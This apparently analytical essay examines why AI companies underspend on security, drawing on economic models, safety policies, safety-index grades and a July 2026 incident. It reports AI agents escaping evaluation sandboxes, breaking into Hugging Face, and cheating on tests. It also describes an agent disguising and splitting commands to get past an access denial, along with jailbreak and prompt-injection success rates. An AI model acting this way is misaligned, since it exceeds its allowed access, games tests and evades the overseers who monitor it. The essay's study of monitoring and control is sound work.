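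The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, shows why a large defensive effort can achieve little. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a lone attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours a year finds one of them. A defender who tests it for 10 million hours in the same year, 10,000 times as long, finds 100,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 10%. Anderson also describes ways to improve these odds, such as removing a whole class of bugs with a single fix or making the critical part of the system small enough to check completely.

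### The company's loss and everyone else's

Suppose a company wants to protect its model weights against theft. The chance of theft is 10% without new spending, and the first $10 million would halve it. A simple formula from one of Gordon and Loeb's families fits this case:

*S* = *v* / (1 + *αz*), with *α* = 1 per $10 million

The best spending is then:

*z* = (√(*αvL*) − 1) / *α*

If the theft would cost the company $1 billion, *αvL* is 10 and the company should spend about $22 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 3.2%. But if the theft would cost society as a whole $100 billion, for instance because the thief uses the model for cyberattacks, *αvL* is 1,000. The best amount to spend is then about $306 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 0.3%.

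The two amounts differ because of the externality, the harm to people who don't decide how much to spend. The extra $285 million would prevent about $2.8 billion in expected losses, but it would save the company only about $28 million, so a company that looks only at its own losses won't spend it.

The result depends heavily on the price of security and on how well the company judges the risk:

| Case | Company spends | Chance of theft afterwards | Best spending for society |
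|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $22 million | 3.2% | $306 million |
| Security at half the price | $17 million | 2.2% | $219 million |
| Security at ten times the price | Nothing | 10% | $900 million |
| Company thinks the risk is 2.5%, but it is 10% | $6 million | 6.3% | $306 million |

When security costs ten times as much, even the first dollar spent on it saves the company less than a dollar, while the amount that would be best for society triples. A company may therefore spend nothing on an expensive safeguard against harm that falls mostly on outsiders. When security costs half as much, the company spends less but ends up safer, so a small budget doesn't prove that protection is poor. In the last row, security costs the same as in the original example, but the company spends too little because it has misjudged the risk.

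This example goes beyond the intended scope of Gordon and Loeb's model. They exclude catastrophic losses and national assets because they assume that a company treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a certain loss equal to the average. People usually pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, so $306 million is probably too low for society.

There is some evidence that ordinary companies give little or no weight to outsiders' losses when they decide on security spending. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) found this in interviews with executives for the US Department of Homeland Security, reported in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. The interviews are more than ten years old and did not concern AI companies, some of whose leaders often talk about harm to the public. But every type of company surveyed also had trouble estimating what future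 breaches would cost, a problem AI companies are likely to share. The researchers add that executives tend to prefer projects that bring in money over those that prevent losses, because stock markets reward revenue growth.

Anderson describes the same problem in early attacks on websites, in which criminals took over thousands of private computers and used them to flood a site with traffic. Their owners might happily have spent $100 to protect themselves, but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop their machines from being used against Amazon. OpenAI was in a similar position before July 2026, because better sandboxes in its research systems would have protected another company, Hugging Face.

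Whoever bears the loss from a security failure also has more reason to spend security money well. When a customer disputed a cash withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

### Where the 37% limit fails

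The limit depends on the shape of *S*, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for other shapes. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it does not always hold by constructing a formula for *S* that meets all of their conditions and makes it worth spending up to half of the expected loss. After he relaxed one technical condition, the best amount to spend could come close to the whole expected loss.

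His formulas describe threats that a fixed sum of money removes completely or almost completely. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million, and each dollar it spends on security reduces that expected loss by the same amount until the loss reaches zero at $95 million of spending. Each dollar then prevents about $1.05 of loss, so the company should spend the full $95 million.

The limit also does not hold for large one-off costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and can add to it in small steps. Protection against the most capable states does not fit this assumption, because a shielded room with one wall missing is of little use. Suppose a shielded building would remove an expected loss of $100 million. The company should build it if it costs $95 million, but should build nothing if it costs $120 million, even though the building may still be worth that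 cost to society.

Everything in the model happens at a single moment, so it doesn't account for the company acting later or a competitor acting first. Both possibilities matter a great deal to AI companies.

### Customers can't see what they would be paying for

A company could recover some of its security costs if customers paid more for a safer product. But Anderson and Moore point out that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for improving it.

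Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only bad cars are left on the market. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

A bank choosing between two AI models can compare their prices, test scores and speed, but it can't inspect the networks where the companies keep the weights. If one company charges 5% more to pay for better protection, the bank sees only the higher price. Safeguards on requests fare even worse with customers, who notice them mainly when they block harmless work.

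Better information would solve only part of the problem, because theft of a model's weights may not harm a customer such as a bank. The bank's service continues as before while the thief uses the stolen copy against someone else. Customers have a much better reason to pay for protecting their own data.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post, objects to the comparison with used cars because sellers often don't know how good their security is either. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly all companies rated their security as equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. AI companies have similar blind spots. OpenAI, for example, took a week to discover the Hugging Face break-in. A company that can't measure its own security has trouble proving it to customers, and may also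 think it has spent enough.

Independent inspection could help with both problems, but only if the inspectors are good. According to Anderson and Moore, some evaluation schemes have been so badly run that approved products were less secure than products chosen at random. Anderson warns about schemes in which the seller pays the inspector. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules meant to prevent this. Outside reviewers of the company's risk reports may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies. However, the policy automatically requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, and that review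 may be private or cover only parts of the report.

### When waiting pays

A company that hasn't yet paid for a safeguard can still buy it later, when it knows more about the threat and the price may have fallen, as it did for Anthropic's chat classifiers. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn called this a "wait-and-see" approach in 2003. They treated security spending like a financial option, which has value because its owner can decide later whether to use it.

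Whether waiting saves money depends on how quickly the company can build the safeguard once it is needed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a foreign state will start trying to steal a company's model in three years. The safeguard costs $100 million now but will cost $60 million then. If the state tries, each year without the safeguard costs the company $200 million on average.

- If the company builds now, it pays $100 million and is ready in time.
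- If it waits and can build the safeguard in a month, its expected cost is 30% × ($60 million + $17 million), or about $23 million.
- If it waits and the safeguard takes three years to build, its expected cost is 30% × ($60 million + $600 million), or $198 million.

With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if the company can build the safeguard in less than about 16 months. Waiting therefore makes sense for a classifier that engineers can retrain within weeks, but not for shielded buildings or new chips, which take too long to build. Waiting is riskier still when the harm is permanent, because a company that starts building after a theft is too late to keep the model from the thief.

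Waiting for security systems to get cheaper can also slow the fall in their price. Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper because the company ran an expensive version, paid researchers to improve it and published the results. Competitors that waited can now use the same ideas without having paid for the early versions, but they would have had fewer ideas to use if every company had waited.

Some companies behave as the theory predicts. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the security company RSA, and found that companies increased their security spending immediately and significantly after a breach. In their survey, companies with a recent major breach also spent a different share of their technology budgets on security than other companies did.

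A sudden increase in spending doesn't prove that the earlier delay was sensible, though. A company that had carefully weighed the risk and chosen to wait would spend more once the threat became real, but so would one that had neglected the risk. Gordon and colleagues themselves use similar cases, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, as evidence that companies spend too little even to protect their own interests.

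### What a rival gains by skipping the cost

Anderson thinks speed matters so much in software because early leaders tend to stay ahead. A product becomes more useful as more people use it, customers find it hard to switch, and other companies build on whatever is most popular. He describes the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in such a market. Strict security can also drive away the outside developers a new product needs, because it makes their work harder.

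His account only partly fits AI. Customers can switch models fairly easily, as Hugging Face did when its usual model refused to help. But the leading companies are so close together that one can lose its lead after a short delay, even if few of its existing customers leave.

Competition can lead two companies to neglect safeguards that both would like to have. Suppose neither company is ahead, and each could spend six weeks improving its safeguards. If only one does the work, the other gains a lead worth $200 million at the first company's expense. A company that skips the work expects to lose $50 million because of its weaker protection. The table shows what one company gains or loses compared with the case in which both do the work.

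| | Rival does the work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company does the work** | 0 | −$200 million |
| **Company skips it** | +$150 million | −$50 million |

The company is $150 million better off if it skips the work, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip it and each loses $50 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma disappears if weak protection would cost a company more than $200 million, because doing the work is then better whatever the rival does.

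### What the companies wrote about their rivals

The companies' safety policies show that they take this pressure seriously. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other company has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

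Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that adopting its own protective measures "may depend" on other organisations adopting similar ones, since the measures would protect society only if all the organisations did so. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

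METR still listed version 2 of OpenAI's framework as current in December 2025. Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0 by then, so the wording of its clause may have changed.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version keeps the new structure. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises three of the policy's four categories of danger.

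| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 measures | Make a strong case that neither ordinary use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| AI replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Stop even well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about SL4 |
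| AI automates research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of AI development and publish risk reports | Reach about SL4, and prevent misuse even by senior insiders such as the chief executive |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had previously presented some of these industry recommendations as its own commitments. For example, Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy a future standard that would protect against theft by states, but the new policy lists SL4 only among the measures for the whole industry.

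Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes it hard to persuade others to act. Governments have moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States has turned against regulation. Finally, a single company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

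Cost explains less of the underspending than the argument about competition would suggest. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It expects trouble at higher levels, where the obstacles include missing technology as well as expense. In May 2025, the company also made its security standard easier to meet by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders. It justified the change without mentioning competitors, saying that too few employees could steal the model to affect the risk much and that dangerous users were more likely to rely on a jailbreak.

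The rewrite also changed what happens when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has weak safeguards before it may reduce its own, so under uncertainty it has to keep them. Anthropic's new policy works the other way round. The company commits to delay a model that can largely automate AI research in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
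- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them may have weak safeguards, which is also when competitive pressure is strongest. Strong evidence about every competitor will be hard to get because outsiders can see so little of a company's security.

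Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protection would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. This is a reasonable concern, but every company can make the same argument. Suppose six developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping would only reduce the total from about 6% to 5%. If all six accept that as a reason to continue, the risk stays at about 6%.

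Anthropic's policy partly guards against this reasoning. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison in its risk report, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An ordinary report needs approval only from the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. The company can still use the argument, but these rules make it harder to do so casually.

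The policy also lets Anthropic be more cautious than it has promised. In a version issued in April 2026, the company clarified that it might pause even when neither commitment applied. The clauses show only what the companies have reserved the right to do under pressure. Anthropic later delayed its next base model, and OpenAI paused training twice, so both have acted more cautiously than they reserved the right to.

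### Why companies might spend enough anyway

Theft of the weights could cost an AI company far more than the $1 billion in the example. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion that March. If a theft destroyed 5% of that value, the loss would be about $43 billion. Under the original formula, the company would then spend about $196 million in its own interest, nearly two-thirds of the $306 million society would want.

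A 5% loss is far from certain. Gordon and colleagues found that major breaches often hurt a company's earnings in the same year but usually had no significant long-term effect on its finances. Their cases may be a poor guide to the theft of model weights, which are an AI company's main product, because a retailer that loses customers' card numbers still has its shops. The damage also depends on who steals the weights. A competitor could use a stolen model to win customers, while an intelligence agency would probably use it in secret and leave the company's sales untouched.

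Theft of a model's weights harms the company that owns them, but if a customer uses the model to help make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm falls on people with no connection to the company. A company that considers only its own losses would therefore protect its weights better than it protects the public from misuse.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3, which is better than the SL2 that Thiergart described in 2025, but it says the companies have powerful incentives to do little more. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Unauthorised users reached an unreleased model through a contractor's access, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about the model early, and the company accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. Configuring a publishing system correctly costs little, so expense probably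 doesn't explain that lapse.

Business customers give companies another reason to spend, because banks and government agencies may ask detailed questions about security before they sign a contract. Large customers can ask for evidence that individuals never see, which partly solves the problem that buyers can't easily judge how good a company's security is. However, they are most likely to ask about their own data. Measures such as access controls and logs can protect both the data and the model's weights, but a bank has little reason to pay for a shielded room around a model.

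Finally, a few large companies that compete for years may be able to cooperate. In the earlier example, a company that skips the work gains $150 million once. If its rival responds by skipping the work from then on, each company loses $50 million in every later round, which cancels the gain after three rounds. Two companies that expect to compete for longer than that should both do the work.

The companies have already coordinated on publishing policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023. METR reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that four more joined later. Publishing a policy costs much less than following it, so these agreements are only weak evidence that companies would share a large expense.

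*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a more demanding agreement, in which companies would commit to protecting their riskiest internal models at about SL4. Because the agreement would cover only some models, companies could test the stricter rules before applying them everywhere. An agreement could also make security cheaper. Under Anthropic's recommendations, companies that accept a credible set of common rules would not have to treat one another as potential thieves, though they would still need protection against everyone else.

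This kind of cooperation requires companies to notice when a rival cheats, which is difficult when security is hidden. They must also expect to keep competing with each other. If a company believes that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation is much less likely to deter it from cheating.

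## Which safeguards have companies adopted, and does cost explain the gaps?

Companies have not adopted the cheapest safeguards first. Anthropic turned on its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, when the technique required about 24% more computing, and OpenAI introduced similar ones two months later. Yet in June 2026, four of nine leading developers still had no published safety framework of their own, although writing one takes little more than staff time.

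### The record at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table lists the main steps at these two companies in order.

| Date | Company | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Classifiers against biological weapons, with exemptions for vetted organisations |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Classifiers against biological weapons in ChatGPT agent |
| About October 2025 | OpenAI | Monitoring of coding agents that its own staff use |
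| December 2025 | OpenAI | Plans for layered cybersecurity safeguards and trusted access for defenders |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Much broader blocking in cybersecurity and biology for Fable 5, and 30 days of data retention |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Classifier for escape attempts in higher-risk training environments |
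| September 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of all outside use of Astra with tools |

Both companies began with biology, and both acted before they knew that their models needed the protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. A classifier flagged content related to biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether it was safe to show the user. OpenAI ran this system on all the product's traffic, including the agent's calls to outside tools, and set up a process to ban users who sought help with a biological weapon.

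OpenAI also prepared early for cyberattacks. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). TechInformed reports that the company was planning as if every new model could reach that level and was building safeguards before release.

OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding agents with less publicity. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported on 20 March that the system had been running for five months, so it started in about October 2025. A model read each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. Of tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 raised a moderate alert, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. No session outside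 these tests raised an alert at the highest level.

The monitor also found cases that staff would probably have missed. In one session, an agent got an "Access is denied" message, then disguised its commands and split them into small pieces to get around the restriction. OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewording them made such attempts rarer. The rewording cost almost nothing, but OpenAI needed a monitor to discover the problem. OpenAI could not say with confidence how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

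### How long adoption took

A new method can reach the public quickly when the company that invents it also uses it. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and was protecting a public model with classifiers of this kind by May, less than five months later. Activation probes took somewhat longer. Anthropic's researchers published their comparison of probes in 2025 and tried a probe-based system on real traffic that December, but the system did not yet block anyone.

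OpenAI's biological classifiers came two months after Anthropic's, but OpenAI says its safeguards built on more than a year of work in biology and chemistry. The two companies were probably developing them in parallel, so the gap is a poor measure of how fast one company copies another. Both companies also extended their monitoring of training in August 2026, but each was responding to break-ins by its own models.

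The longest delay, ten months, was inside OpenAI, which was monitoring its coding agents by October 2025 but did not require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools until August 2026. Monitoring of outside use of Astra followed in September. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered every internal deployment with tools and most other uses of its frontier models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation in July, about nine months after OpenAI had a working monitor for a different group of agents.

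That monitor was not ready to use everywhere. It checked sessions only after they had ended, which may be too late to stop a break-in. It also missed some traffic, less than 0.1% of the total, mainly from custom or local setups. Research teams' training runs and evaluations may well vary more than the coding tools that all staff share. Even so, ten months is more than twice as long as Anthropic took to get its first classifiers from a research paper to the public.

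### Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the frameworks and practices of nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

Google DeepMind's framework, updated in April 2026, covers misalignment and the company's own use of its models, and the index cites its monitoring commitments as a constructive step. The company had also built its probe-based system against cyberattacks by January. A commitment in a framework doesn't show when a safeguard went into operation, so these dates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

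Meta published a new version in the same month, in which it promises to report on the risks and protections of each frontier model it releases, whether or not the weights are public. Meta also pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

xAI's framework dates from August 2025. According to METR, it relies more heavily on numerical test results than most others do. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a result above the limit to a decision about release, so a model could fail the test and xAI could release it anyway.

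Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had published no framework of their own. They had signed shared commitments, last updated in July 2025, to prepare for security incidents and tell the public about their models' limits.

A company can have safeguards without publishing a framework. Z.ai told the institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical employees, whose work includes jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers. Alibaba Cloud divides the work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team. The index lists no recent progress for DeepSeek.

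Mistral, the leading European developer, had no framework either, though it has signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, in which companies agreed to publish one.

### What independent graders found

The table also includes scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Seven experts in AI and its governance graded each company in six fields, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A, and 0 is an F.

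| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | Latest framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | April 2026 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− | April 2026 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | None |
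| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | None |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | None |

Of the seven companies with scores in both years, only xAI's score fell. Most of the improvements are small, and because the institute has added indicators, a change of a few hundredths means little. The reviewers also thought some companies had moved backwards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

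The scores partly measure how open a company is. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire have the five highest scores. Answering is one of the indicators, and reviewers have little to credit when a company discloses nothing. The index also covers topics outside model safeguards, including military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

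Gray Swan, a security company, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

Even at those low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 25% chance of at least one success against the OpenAI model and a 69% chance against Google's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the user before the twentieth. But the tracker found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

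A single grade for a company can also hide large differences in how its models perform on these tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs on a test of ordinary agent tasks, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8%. On another test, in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent had to read, two other Gemini 4 models resisted the attacks better than any competitor. Results on both tests depend heavily on how a company trains its models, so they are only indirect evidence about the safeguards around those models.

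Gray Swan has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, and it developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. Nvidia doesn't seem to have gained much from the partnership, since one of its models did worst on the test with hidden instructions.

### Why most safeguards don't work on open models

Nearly all the safeguards in the first table run on computers the developer controls. Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as having them stolen, because people can then run the model without these safeguards. The developer could publish a classifier along with the weights, but a user who wanted dangerous answers would not run it.

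The developer can still train the model to refuse, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and test the model before deciding whether to publish it. Other people can undo the refusal training cheaply, as Palisade Research did with Llama 2. The developer can't reverse publication, so the decision to publish has to take the place of most later safeguards.

Some developers, such as Z.ai, publish a model's weights and also run the model for customers. Z.ai can use its classifiers on its own service, but they have no effect when a company like Hugging Face runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

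iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions took over Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Some of the difference may come from weaker training instead of missing safeguards. In either case, cheaper classifiers would not close the gap, because the developer has no way to make people use them.

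Firms that build products on these models have to fill some of the gaps themselves, especially if they run an open model. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but unevenly and more slowly than AI itself is spreading. A policy is only a first step towards a working safeguard. The report adds that the division of responsibility between AI developers and their customers is unclear. For example, a hospital and its chatbot supplier may each assume that the other is monitoring for misuse.

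### Cost or organisation?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put much of the blame on how AI companies are organised. In a September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI did not use them. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from control, which restricts and checks the model from outside. AI companies endorse using several layers of defence, but Kapoor and Narayanan say alignment has received by far the most attention and investment. They want control to become both a specialist job and part of everyone else's job, as cybersecurity already is.

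If cost explains the gaps, we would expect companies to lack mainly expensive safeguards, and companies with less money to lack more of them. If the obstacle is how companies are organised, cheap safeguards should be missing too, particularly where no team is responsible for them.

Money alone doesn't predict the grades. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, earn far more than Anthropic, yet Meta and Google DeepMind score lower. Cost may matter more for small developers, since a team of ten can't build and maintain everything that Anthropic's larger staff can. But cost is a weak excuse for having no framework. METR lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025, including Cohere and Magic, which are much smaller than Alibaba.

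OpenAI's incomplete monitoring fits the cost explanation better. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs of its frontier models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An overhead of roughly 20% gives a company good reason to monitor only the work that seems most dangerous.

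Cost is a less convincing reason for not monitoring evaluations. If evaluations used 5% of all the inference compute that OpenAI might have monitored, monitoring every evaluation would have added 20% of 5%, or 1%, to that compute. OpenAI has not published the real share, but unless it was very large, the company could have monitored its evaluations long before it could afford to monitor everything.

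Anthropic's security campaign in the spring of 2026 also largely missed tests in outside environments. Both companies were spending heavily on security at the time or soon after, so the gap looks more like a shared misjudgement about where the danger was than a decision to save money.

Outsiders made the same mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Exercises in April and June 2025, more than a year before the break-in, had given some warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how participants had to respond to a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do, but a general warning about monitoring would not necessarily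 have led anyone to look at evaluations.

Written policies may have contributed to the misjudgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It has no separate category for a model that acts outside its instructions. OpenAI's early safeguards followed the first two categories, though it began monitoring its coding agents for misalignment without having a category for it. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the framework.

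*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies methods from safety engineering to coding agents inside a typical AI company and finds weaknesses in how published frameworks handle responsibility for governance. The paper reconstructs its scenario from public material, so it can't establish what went wrong inside any particular company.

Closing some gaps that appear organisational may have a hidden cost. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Changing either arrangement takes almost no computing or engineering. But a safety group with the power to stop a release may delay it by weeks, and that delay can cost more than employing the staff who build the safeguards. Companies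 may leave the final decision to executives partly to avoid that expense.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the organisational explanation also has limits. They think known methods would have been enough in July, but they do not think those methods will contain more capable agents. OpenAI's October tests support this view, since its models escaped from rebuilt sandboxes through previously unknown software flaws. Two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three remedies are further research on control and engineering work to turn existing research into usable tools. Companies would have to pay for both even if they were perfectly organised.

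## Do incidents, customers and laws make companies spend more?

Incidents have had the clearest effect so far. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and began searching its old records for similar cases, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Customers have pushed mainly for protection of their own data. New state laws in California and New York cap penalties at a few million dollars per violation, far less than many safeguards cost, but the European Union can fine a large developer more than a billion dollars.

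### The break-in and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

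The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the tests by finding solutions online. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed it would not be enough to pass. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and noticed other agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had communicated.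 Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also been posting on a German wiki, and that outside researchers think employees noticed and shut them down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose this.

OpenAI had already paid for the tool that raised the alert, so more spending would not necessarily have changed the decision of 27 June. Its staff lacked clear rules on when to stop a test, and OpenAI has since tightened those rules.

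Some of the missing protection would also have taken little computing. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI had left such safeguards off because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

### What the search for other cases costs

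After the break-in, OpenAI began searching the records of its training and tests, working backwards month by month. The search uses about 7,000 advanced Nvidia chips, at "a cost of over half a million dollars a day", according to the company's update of 30 September, quoted in Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The records come to about 50 petabytes, and OpenAI estimates that one person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text. The Guardian reported the daily cost on 3 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026).

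The search works in stages, like OpenAI's monitoring of live agents. A broad search picks out possible cases, three rounds of AI review narrow them down, and human investigators examine those that remain. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if a model got around an organisation's security controls without permission or made the organisation's systems less available. It also sends one when it is unsure, so a notice doesn't prove that an agent broke in or saw private information. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe case OpenAI had found.

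At $500,000 a day, the search would cost about $183 million over a full year. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026 and close to $70 billion at the end of September, though the higher figure came from unnamed sources.

- At $40 billion, the search takes 0.46% of revenue.
- At $70 billion, it takes 0.26%.

OpenAI expects the search to take months, so the final cost may be lower. At the same daily rate, the cost from the start of September to the end of December would be about $61 million.

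That is still much more than the $4 million to $15 million that experts estimated for the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in itself, but a company with OpenAI's revenue can easily afford it.

The figure of $500,000 a day probably leaves out most of the labour. Divided by 7,000 chips and 24 hours, it comes to about $3 per chip per hour, a plausible price for the computing alone. The investigators' salaries and the fees of outside advisers, such as the security company CrowdStrike, would be extra.

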